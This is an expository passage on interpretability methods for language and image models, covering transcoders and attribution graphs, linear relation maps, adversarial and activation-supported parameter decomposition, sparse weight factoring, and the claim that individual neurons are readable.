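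ŷ_L = D₁→L a₁ + D₂→L a₂ + … + D_L→L a_L

where a₁ holds the activations of the features that read at layer 1, and D₁→L holds the directions those features write at layer L.

The difference was clear when the team gave an 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the analysis showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer version can't show. If the original model works that way too, the cross-layer version describes it wrongly.

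Ameisen and colleagues then replaced every MLP layer of the 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder for it, which had 10 million features. To exclude trivial cases, they tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The most likely next token stayed the same in half of the test cases. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model at the time, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

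### Building an attribution graph

A replacement that changes half of these predictions can't stand in for the model, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt. They run the original model, measure the difference between each MLP output and its imitation, and add that difference back as an error term. With attention and scales also fixed, the corrected version produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may reach that output in a different way.

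The team then draws an attribution graph, a diagram of which parts influenced which others on this one input. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. The arrow from one feature to another is labeled with the contribution calculated above (activation times connection strength), summed over every direct route through the stream and the attention heads. Error terms have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because nothing explains where they come from.

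Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is to prune the graph. An algorithm calculates what share of each node's input came from each source, ignoring signs, and multiplies the shares along every path to the output. In the example above, Dallas supplied 1.4 of the 1.7 that reached the Texas feature, or 82%. If Texas supplies 30% of the input to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", and that feature supplies half the input to the output, this path carries 0.82 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 12%, of the influence on the output. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%.

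Hundreds of nodes can remain. Researchers read the texts that activate each feature, label it, and merge features that play the same role into groups. They do the grouping by hand because no automatic method covered all the cases they needed. The result is a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by changing features in that model and measuring what happens.

### From Dallas to Austin

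Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

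The graph contained both. In one path, Dallas features activated Texas features, which activated features that promote the word "Austin". In another, features for the word "capital" activated a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general and also activated the Austin features. The Texas and "say a capital" groups also connected directly to the output. The Dallas features also connected directly to the Austin features, a shortcut that skips Texas.

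The researchers finalized their labels and groups before testing them. They then inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and Austin groups but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give completions that were not capitals. Unlike the Kobe Bryant test, these tests measure the effect of one concept on another as well as on the answer.

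Lindsey and colleagues also replaced the intermediate step. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Simply disrupting the model would not be expected to produce the capital of the substituted state, though it could explain a changed answer after inhibition alone. In similar swaps with other places, those that were not US states sometimes needed stronger activation, which suggests that they fitted the mechanism less well.

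The experiments are good evidence that the model can reach its answer through Texas, but they don't measure how much the shortcut contributes. Some of the agreement between features is also automatic, because the method holds features at chosen values up to a certain layer, which forces effects before that layer to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's answers.

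### How often the graphs were informative

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they wrote that even these capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms. In one case, before starting the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model activated features for words that could end it, such as "rabbit". They found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the planned words.

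Error terms cause some of the failures. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Another problem is that a graph shows only active features, while an answer may depend on a feature that something else has switched off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active unless features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer, a researcher has to know which inactive features to look for.

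Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically by comparing how strongly one feature influences another in the graph with the effect of switching off the first feature in the real model. Rankings by these two measures had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. When they changed activations in both the corrected replacement and the real model, the results were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. Short connections in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long chains.

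Others can repeat such work with open versions of the tools. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a library for open models that Anthropic released in May 2025. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since built their own versions of the method and that Anthropic's library now covers small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

### Why attention is hard to trace

Fixing the attention proportions simplifies the arithmetic, but a graph can then show only what information a head moved, not why. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after another "Aunt". Language models complete it with "Sally" using heads that search for an earlier copy of the current word and attend to what came after it. The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer and omits the interesting part, the search for the earlier "Aunt".

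The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. In a separate search, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that were active on correct answers, and intervening on these features changed the model's choice. They could only guess how the features directed attention.

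The query and the key that a head compares each depend on the features at their own position, so each contribution to the result comes from a pair of features. With 235 active features at each position, one head has about 55,000 such pairs for every two positions. The head divides its attention among positions in proportions that must add up to one, so its attention to one position also depends on all the others. Several heads may also share a single job, in which case none of them can be understood alone. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues considered a better treatment of attention one of the most important directions for future work.

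### Connections that hold on every input

An attribution graph describes one input. The connection strength between two features, which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight, is the same on every input, so virtual weights might offer a general map of the model's relations. The researchers had some success with this approach in arithmetic. Among features active on two-digit additions, those for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 connected to features that promote answers ending in 5, as did those for numbers ending in 7 and 8.

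Outside such a narrow subject, many of the strongest virtual weights made no sense. Superposition gives almost every pair of features some connection, even pairs that are never active together. Researchers call a connection an interference weight if it exists only because of superposition and is useless or harmful to the model.

One way to filter out spurious connections is to multiply each virtual weight by the first feature's average activation when the second is active. A weight of 0.9 between features that never occur together then counts as zero, while a weight of 0.3 counts as 0.6 if that average is 2. Many more of the top connections made sense after this correction. But it relies heavily on which features occur together, so it gives a connection a score of zero if the first feature always keeps the second switched off, even though that connection matters.

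Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured the problem directly in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a transcoder with 4,096 features for its MLP layer. They then listed every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million virtual weights. They scored each weight on its effectiveness, which is how much removing it would change the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much removing it would raise the loss, on average over the training text. A weight with negative helpfulness makes the predictions worse.

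In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions". The formula for helpfulness shows why a large weight can be harmful. Suppose the weight adds 2 to the score of "utions" and the model gives that token a probability of 1%. Removing the weight would lower the loss by about 0.009 when some other token comes next, and raise it by about 1.99 when "utions" does. The weight would therefore help on average only if "utions" followed "IN" more than about once in 230 times, and it never did in the training text.

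In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect, and most of the rest were slightly harmful. These shares make the model seem worse than it is, since many of the effects are too small to distinguish from zero. The helpful effects in the sample totaled about 13 times the harmful ones. A weight's effectiveness predicted its helpfulness better than its size, which was a poor predictor. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

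Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, but still left around 100 million weights. Turner and colleagues estimated that 2.4% of the weights would keep 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They concluded that removing interference is not enough to make the model readable, and that researchers probably need a better set of parts than tokens and transcoder features. Interference doesn't depend on the transcoder, however, since the connection from "IN" to "utions" runs directly from an input token to an output token.

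### Factual relations as linear maps

Another line of work starts from relations that people already have names for, such as "is the capital of", and asks how a model gets from the subject to the answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single linear map could replace all the later layers. If s is the list of activations at the last token of "Miles Davis" partway through the model, and o is the final list from which the model predicts "trumpet", the approximation is

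o ≈ βWs + b

The same W and b have to work for every musician. To find W, the researchers measured how much each number in o changed when they slightly altered each number in s, and averaged the results over eight examples. The resulting slopes were too small, so they multiplied W by a constant, β.

They tried 47 relations, mostly on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method they tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. To check that the maps reflect something the model uses, they ran the maps backwards to calculate what change to s would turn "trumpet" into "guitar". Making that change often altered the model's answer as intended. Each map summarises many layers at once, so it can't show which weights produce the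 answer.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that whether a relation is linear depends on how often its subjects and answers appear together in the training text. Edits like the one to Miles Davis worked almost every time once the pairs in a relation had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for one model with 7 billion parameters, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for a model with 1 billion. It made no difference whether a model reached its threshold early or late in training.

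Whether a relation appears linear also depends on the method used to test it. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map to match the model's probabilities and found linear relations that the 2023 method had missed. Linearity varied with the model, the layer and sometimes the wording of the question. For the tense of a sentence, their map closely matched the probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but matched those of a smaller Gemma model less well.

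In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) presented evidence that the maps extract broad properties shared by many relations, such as "country of", rather than representing each relation separately. They compressed the 47 maps from 788 million numbers to under a million without losing accuracy. They also applied each map to the subjects of every other relation, and many of the maps worked on relations they had not been fitted to. One map might find the country that goes with a capital city and also the country that goes with a dish.

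Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, reached a similar view by a different method. In the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3, a linear map agreed with the model on 87.5% of capital cities but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They measured how prominent each answer already was in the model's representation of the subject, using only the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with the subject's name in the gap. Across 28 relations, this score correlated at 0.74 with how well the linear map worked. Whether a relation is linear therefore seems to depend largely on how prominent the answer is before the prompt mentions the relation. Some high agreement rates overstate how well the map works, because the test checks only the first token of an answer. For the university a person attended, the model's answer began with "University"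 for 54 of 91 people, so a map could match the model without distinguishing between those people.

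## The view that the parameters themselves should be taken apart

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe a network's activations. Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and their colleagues at Goodfire argue that researchers should take apart the parameters instead, because the parameters and the activation functions do the computing.

Bushnaq and colleagues object that a transcoder is a different kind of function from the layer it imitates. It usually has many more units, so it can perform computations that the layer can't, and a close match between their outputs doesn't prove that the two work the same way. As a result, they argue, researchers can't easily turn a finding about transcoder features into a precise change to the weights, or predict what the network will do with kinds of text they haven't studied.

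Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original. Any selection of these pieces is a set of weights for the same network, so researchers can run it and see what it does. The same procedure works for attention and MLP matrices. The method assumes the network is modular, meaning it doesn't use all of its parts on every input. If every input needed every weight equally, no decomposition would make the network simpler.

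Bushnaq and colleagues want the pieces to meet four conditions:

- They add up to the network's weights.
- Only a few of them are necessary on any one input.
- Researchers can switch off the unnecessary ones, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

### From toy models to a language model

The team's first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, appeared in early 2025. Each piece held a value for every parameter in the network, so storing a hundred pieces took as much memory as a hundred copies of the network. The method chose the pieces that mattered on an input by using attributions, estimates of how much each piece influenced the output.

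Stochastic Parameter Decomposition followed in mid-2025 and used much smaller pieces, called subcomponents. Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix and has rank one, so it reads one direction and writes one direction. This version also replaced the attributions with a helper network that predicts which subcomponents are necessary, and tested the predictions by turning the other subcomponents down at random. The team used both methods mainly on toy models, and other researchers applied the stochastic version to one layer of GPT-2 small.

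The team found two faults when it moved to language models. Random ablations could leave the output almost intact while carefully chosen ones made the predictions worse than random guesses. Some subcomponents also did two unrelated jobs, one when their reading was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. The 2026 version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), searches for the most damaging ablations during training and adds a penalty that discourages subcomponents from doing several jobs.

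### A matrix with two subcomponents

A subcomponent that reads the direction v and writes the direction u has the matrix uvᵀ, which maps an input x to (v · x)u. Suppose a weight matrix with rows (3, 1) and (3, −3) is the sum of two subcomponents, P and T.

| Subcomponent | Reads | Writes | Rows of its matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) and (0, 0) |
| T | (1, −1) | (1, 3) | (1, −1) and (3, −3) |

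On the input (2, 2), the whole matrix gives (8, 0). P has a reading of 4 and writes (8, 0), while T has a reading of 0 and writes nothing. P alone therefore produces the output, although none of the four weights in the original matrix is zero. On the input (3, 1), P writes (8, 0) again and T writes (2, 6), so both are needed to produce the correct output, (10, 6).

The same matrix could also be split by column, into one subcomponent with the rows (3, 0) and (3, 0) and another with the rows (0, 1) and (0, −3). On the input (2, 2), these would output (6, 6) and (2, −6), so both would be necessary. If the network often receives inputs like (2, 2), P and T give a shorter description of what it does. VPD chooses among the many possible splits by favoring such shorter descriptions. It can also use more subcomponents than a matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate computations on features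 in superposition.

### Causal importance and masks

For each subcomponent at each position in the text, the helper network predicts a causal importance, g, between 0 and 1. An importance of 0 means researchers can turn the subcomponent down by any amount without changing the model's output, and 1 means they can't turn it down at all without changing the output.

VPD tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask, m, which can take any value between its importance and 1:

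m = g + (1 − g) × r

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + mₙuₙvₙᵀ

Here r is a number between 0 and 1, and W′ is the matrix that temporarily replaces the original. On the input (2, 2), P can have an importance of 1 and T an importance of 0, because the result is (8, 0) whatever T's mask is. On the input (3, 1), a mask of 0.5 on T would change the result from (10, 6) to (9, 3). If that changes the model's predictions, training has to raise T's importance.

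The helper network that Bushnaq and colleagues used is a transformer. It receives the activations that enter all 24 matrices of the model, and unlike the model, it can use the text that comes after a position. Its dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model has.

### Why subcomponents that cancel both count

Suppose that, on some input, one subcomponent raises the score of a token by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Switching both off changes nothing, so both could be given an importance of 0 and still pass a test that removed all the supposedly unnecessary parts at once. But switching off only one changes the score by 5, and masks of 0.9 and 0.2 change it by 3.5. VPD requires the output to stay nearly the same under every permitted combination of masks, so both subcomponents must have an importance close to 1. A description that omitted both would miss that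 the network computes two large effects that cancel.

The strict rule also excludes decompositions that only memorise. Without it, a method could invent a separate piece for each text in the training data, mark only that piece as important for that text, and choose its weights to reproduce the model's output. The result would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about the network. With the rule, VPD's masks would also switch on many of the other pieces and ruin the output.

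If the rule holds, researchers can also combine explanations. When one set of subcomponents explains the output on one text and another set explains the output on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

Nobody can test every combination of masks, and random samples can miss the worst ones. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each change a token's score by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards. Random masks typically change the score by about 0.3, but keeping the 50 that raise it and removing the 50 that lower it changes the score by 5. VPD looks for harmful combinations by repeatedly adjusting the masks in whichever direction increases the error. It makes three adjustments for each batch of training text and carries the masks over to the next batch.

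### The five loss terms

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the helper network together to reduce

loss = 0.5 × adversarial + 0.5 × random + 0.0002 × importance + 0.0001 × frequency + 10⁷ × leftover

- The adversarial term measures how far the model's predictions move under the most damaging masks found so far. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
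- The random term is the same measure under random masks. It keeps training from stalling early on and from concentrating only on the worst cases.
- The importance term adds up gᵖ over all subcomponents, so it favours using few of them on each input. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 costs 0.01 at the start and about 0.40 at the end, so small importances increasingly have to drop to zero.
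- The frequency term multiplies each gᵖ by log₂(1 + F), where F is the total of gᵖ for that subcomponent over the batch. A subcomponent that is fully important at 1,000 positions costs about 9,970, while two that share the same positions equally cost about 8,970. The importance term would be 1,000 in both cases and would give no reason to separate two jobs.
- The leftover term is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. VPD keeps this difference as an extra piece, so that everything adds up exactly, and always gives it an importance of 0.

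Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled measure of how simple a subcomponent is. Rank one and the frequency term are substitutes that worked well enough in practice, and there may be better ones.

### Results on the 67-million-parameter model

The team decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of the four-layer language model described earlier, but not its token table. VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. The model has more neurons than this (12,288), which is relevant to the dispute over whether neurons mix concepts. An average of 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of those in use, had an importance above zero at each position. Of these, 92 were in the last layer and only 19 in the second.

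How well the decomposition reproduces the model depends on what happens to the subcomponents that the helper network marks as unimportant. The original model has a loss of 2.71.

| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with unimportant ones turned down at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
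| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents therefore add up to a good copy of the weights, but the short description, which uses about 205 subcomponents per position, performs only as well as the model did after about 12% of its training. The equivalent figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary was about 10%, but that dictionary replaced the activations at a single point, whereas VPD replaces every attention and MLP matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the comparison assumes the two models were trained with similar efficiency.

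The results under adversarial masks are worse. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so masks found with 160 or more steps make the predictions worse than that model's, even though they alter only supposedly unimportant parts.

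The team thinks much greater robustness is achievable, but doesn't think complete robustness should be the goal. In a network with superposition, unused parts add a little noise that normally cancels out. A thorough enough search can keep all the noise that pushes one way and remove the rest, as in the example with 100 subcomponents. So the team makes the search use the same masks for many texts at once, so that it finds systematic faults rather than the noise of one text. The team can't say how much robustness is needed to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model.

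To test whether the subcomponents are interpretable, the researchers gave a language model several texts that activate a subcomponent and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. With importances below 0.1 filtered out, subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features. VPD also didn't divide its parts more finely when more subcomponents were available. It always used between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly stricter count, as the number available ranged from half to four times the original. The number of transcoder features in use, by contrast, grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

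### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders, both separate and cross-layer, and used them to replace all four of the model's MLP layers at once. For the same number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did. This was true whether they counted active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP layer or the parameters in those parts.

The comparison was uneven, however, because VPD is trained to preserve the model's final predictions, while a standard transcoder is trained to reproduce the output of its own layer. When the team trained further transcoders on the final predictions, VPD's general advantage disappeared. The best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.2, compared with about 0.4 for VPD.

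These transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained in. Some were trained with the original model's activations as input to every layer. When they instead received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders, they raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. Those trained with the errors present also failed when they received the original activations. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 across all conditions. The team concludes that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors, which improves the predictions without describing the model. Transcoders trained individually were more robust, but four of them together still raised the loss by 0.56 to 0.99.

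### Attention spread over several heads

VPD may help most with attention, where attribution graphs from transcoders show what information a head moved but not why. One large matrix produces the queries for all six heads in a layer, and another produces the keys. A subcomponent of either matrix can therefore contribute to several heads at once, and most subcomponents do.

The score that a head gives to an earlier position is a sum over pairs of subcomponents, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. If x is the residual stream at the current position and y the stream at the earlier one, each pair contributes

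(v_query · x) × (u_query · u_key) × (v_key · y)

The middle factor also depends on the distance between the two positions, because the model rotates queries and keys to encode order. The second layer uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, so there are only 720 pairs to examine for each head.

One pair of subcomponents accounts for a common behaviour, attending to the token just before the current one. Both subcomponents are important on more than 96% of tokens, and they interact most strongly at short distances. One head attends to the previous token more than the other heads do, but the pair works in several heads. Ablating its query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. There is weak evidence that the heads use this shared pattern to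 bring forward different information.

The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which draws attention to the last boundary in the text. A more selective query subcomponent responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It has a strong reading on most of these verbs, but it needs a matching key to have any effect, so it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before them. The mechanism is crude and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

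### Tracing a pronoun

Bushnaq and colleagues also built attribution graphs from subcomponents. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". To find the subcomponents responsible, they recalculated the importances for this one prediction, which left 150 subcomponents.

In one of the two strongest paths to the answer, "princess" activates MLP subcomponents in the first layer, including one that responds to women's names but also to some scientific text. Attention in the last layer then carries the information about gender to the position of "lost". Removing the subcomponent that writes this information changes the model's top prediction to "his". In the other path, MLP subcomponents in the third layer respond to the verb and promote pronouns.

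The researchers also looked for a smaller graph, with the fewest subcomponents that could produce "her" when everything else was switched off. They found six, which lie on the same two paths. With only these six active, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. Under adversarial masks it fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the larger graph. The six are enough to promote "her" but not to hold back the parts of the model that favour other words. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same weakness, because the methods used to find them only tested the circuits with everything else switched off.

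The prompt "The prince lost" gave a similar graph that shared 95 subcomponents with the first. The path for female gender was missing, and the corresponding parts were less specific to men. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only the six main subcomponents from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model defaults to "his" unless something indicates a woman.

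These graphs are also incomplete because nobody can calculate the model's output from them alone. Each graph shows how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a particular text, but that influence passes through activation functions, and the graph reduces the interaction to a single number. The team has begun to study these interactions directly.

### Editing emoticons by hand

If subcomponents are real parts of the model's method, changing one should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by trying to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o", without changing its predictions after other colons.

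They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP output matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, and edited one. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with the direction for the token "o". Because the subcomponent's reading is negative on emoticons, they negated the new direction so that the two minus signs would cancel. The model then gave "o" a high probability in emoticons.

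For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to a weight matrix and a common way to fine-tune a model. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. An adapter trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the manual edit did. They describe the example as cherry-picked, because the model happened to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The edit shows that researchers can use a subcomponent to change a model in a way they understand, but not that this works better than ordinary training. Manual editing might be useful when examples are scarce.

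A mechanism can involve many matrices, so subcomponents still have to be grouped into larger components. The team's grouping method considers only which subcomponents are important at the same position, so it can't detect mechanisms whose parts act at different positions. The researchers have also studied only a few behaviours of one small model, and applying VPD to another model requires retuning several settings.

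### Using activation features to guide the decomposition

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that weights alone don't determine which decomposition is right, and that activations can supply the missing information. Their method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), trains a sparse autoencoder and a set of rank-one subcomponents together. Each feature is paired with one subcomponent, which is on when the feature is active and off otherwise. If gᵢ is 1 or 0 accordingly, the output of the matrix becomes

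ŷ = g₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + g₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + … + gₙ(vₙ · x)uₙ

ASPD trains ŷ to match the matrix's real output and the features to reconstruct the residual stream. Its learning signal comes directly from the matrix under study, whereas VPD's has to pass through all the later layers, so ASPD is easier to use on large models. Unlike VPD, ASPD doesn't require the subcomponents to add up to the original matrix or to survive ablation in any combination, so it is closer to an imitation of the matrix than to a decomposition in the strict sense.

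Cao and colleagues tested ASPD on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters. In an odd-one-out test with a chance score of 20%, ASPD's subcomponents for the Qwen matrix scored 57%, while those the team obtained with VPD scored 22%. Filtering out VPD's low importances raised its score only to 26%. A transcoder that the team adapted to a single matrix scored 60%, so a good score did not require the pairing with features.

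The editing test was similar. The researchers removed the subcomponents with the most influence on a chosen feature and measured what share of the total change in features occurred in that feature. On Qwen, the share was 5.3% for ASPD, 5.0% for the transcoder and 2.0% for VPD, so most of the change was in other features. ASPD was 6.7 times as precise as removing subcomponents at random and the transcoder 2.5 times, but these ratios differ mainly because random removal was less precise for ASPD than for the transcoder.

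The only model the team decomposed completely was GPT-2 small, which they split into 442,368 subcomponents. They used these to re-examine how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified attention heads that detect the repeated name and stop the model from choosing it. Using ASPD, the team found subcomponents in two early heads that signal the repetition, and traced their connections to a head in a later layer that suppresses the name. Removing one pair of query and key subcomponents from that later head greatly weakened its usual attention pattern. Some subcomponents were less specific than expected. For example, one represents "a token that follows a name", where the team had looked for "a token that follows John".

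### Factoring a matrix into sparse parts

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each matrix as the product of two matrices, A and B, in which most entries are zero, without using a helper network. Each column of A is paired with a row of B to form a rank-one unit that reads only a few of the input numbers and writes to only a few of the output numbers. These units are always on and are simple because they have few connections, whereas a subcomponent in VPD can read and write every number but is important on only a few inputs.

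An algorithm finds the factors by adjusting A and B in turn until their product gives nearly the same outputs as the original matrix on a sample of activations. For one matrix in GPT-2 small, a few thousand tokens were enough for a close match, whereas transcoders and a modified VPD needed about a million. Yan and colleagues modified VPD because the original never matched the model closely enough for a fair comparison. They are the second team to get poor results from VPD on a single matrix. Both teams trained it themselves as a rival to their own method, so the poor results may be partly due to insufficient tuning.

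The researchers then looked for the units that matter in four tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun or a number larger than another. In models up to Qwen3.5-27B, Sparse Weight Decomposition needed fewer connections than the transcoder or the modified VPD to preserve the model's performance. This measure favours a method designed to have few connections, and it doesn't show that the units are easier to understand. Four of the six high-ranking units they inspected in the number task responded to numbers, quantities or measurements. The researchers warn against assuming that every unit has a single meaning or works independently.

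A part of the network with few connections may not always be a natural one. The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, so rotating them could turn a few connections to the stream into many. Connections to individual neurons don't have this problem.

Errors accumulate when the method replaces all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, giving a loss of 3.90. Retraining the nonzero entries on 16 million tokens reduced the loss to 3.44, about the same as a model trained with sparse weights from the start on 2.9 billion tokens. But the retrained factors are no longer just a rewriting of GPT-2's own weights. Another variant, which uses only the weights and no activations, stays closer to the original matrix, but the model predicts text less well when most entries are zero. Yan and colleagues suggest applying this variant at each step of a model's training to follow how its circuits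 form, but they have not yet tried it.

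## The view that individual neurons are already readable

Researchers have to construct features and subcomponents before they begin to study a network, but its neurons already exist. A researcher who could read neurons directly would need no helper network and would have no leftover error. Most of the field once thought this was hopeless, and Anthropic (2023) rejected neurons as the parts to study. In the company's one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did.

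OpenAI got a similar result that year. GPT-4 wrote explanations of neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, and the researchers tested how well each explanation predicted when its neuron was active. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, argues in an October 2026 essay that most neurons are readable and that the field, himself included, misread the evidence. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. The superposition hypothesis implies that each neuron groups things together nearly arbitrarily, so a researcher can learn almost nothing from the grouping. Cammarata thinks networks still group related things even when they are short of neurons. If so, researchers can study the network directly without first separating its features.

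### Two famous examples reread

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Earlier researchers looked for a property that cats and cars share and found none. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a pointed shape that opens outwards, like a V. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), foxes' faces, rising flames and jets of water also activate the neuron strongly, and soft, round shapes suppress it.

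He blames the mistake partly on an old algorithm that generates an image to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* explains that the training photographs included so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these images. His team made the algorithm follow the patterns of activation that real photographs produce, and also looked at what suppressed the neuron most. One reason to prefer the V shape is that it accounts for more images than "cats and cars" did. But people are good at finding a shape that unites pictures they have already seen, so one reinterpreted neuron is limited evidence.

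The other example had more to do with superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. His team traced the connections, switched off parts of the network, and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. Both the car and dog circuits use that information.

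Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of none in the literature. Without this example, the case that superposition occurs in real networks is weaker, but experiments on toy models still show that it can occur.

### Newer image models and a shortage of neurons

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the network's design, which made its later layers learn badly. He trained a ConvNeXt, a more modern design with residual connections, on the same images and with about as many parameters. 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

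He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one covering many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Sparse autoencoders similarly divide concepts more finely as their dictionaries grow, but the researcher chooses the dictionary size, whereas the number of neurons is a property of the network.

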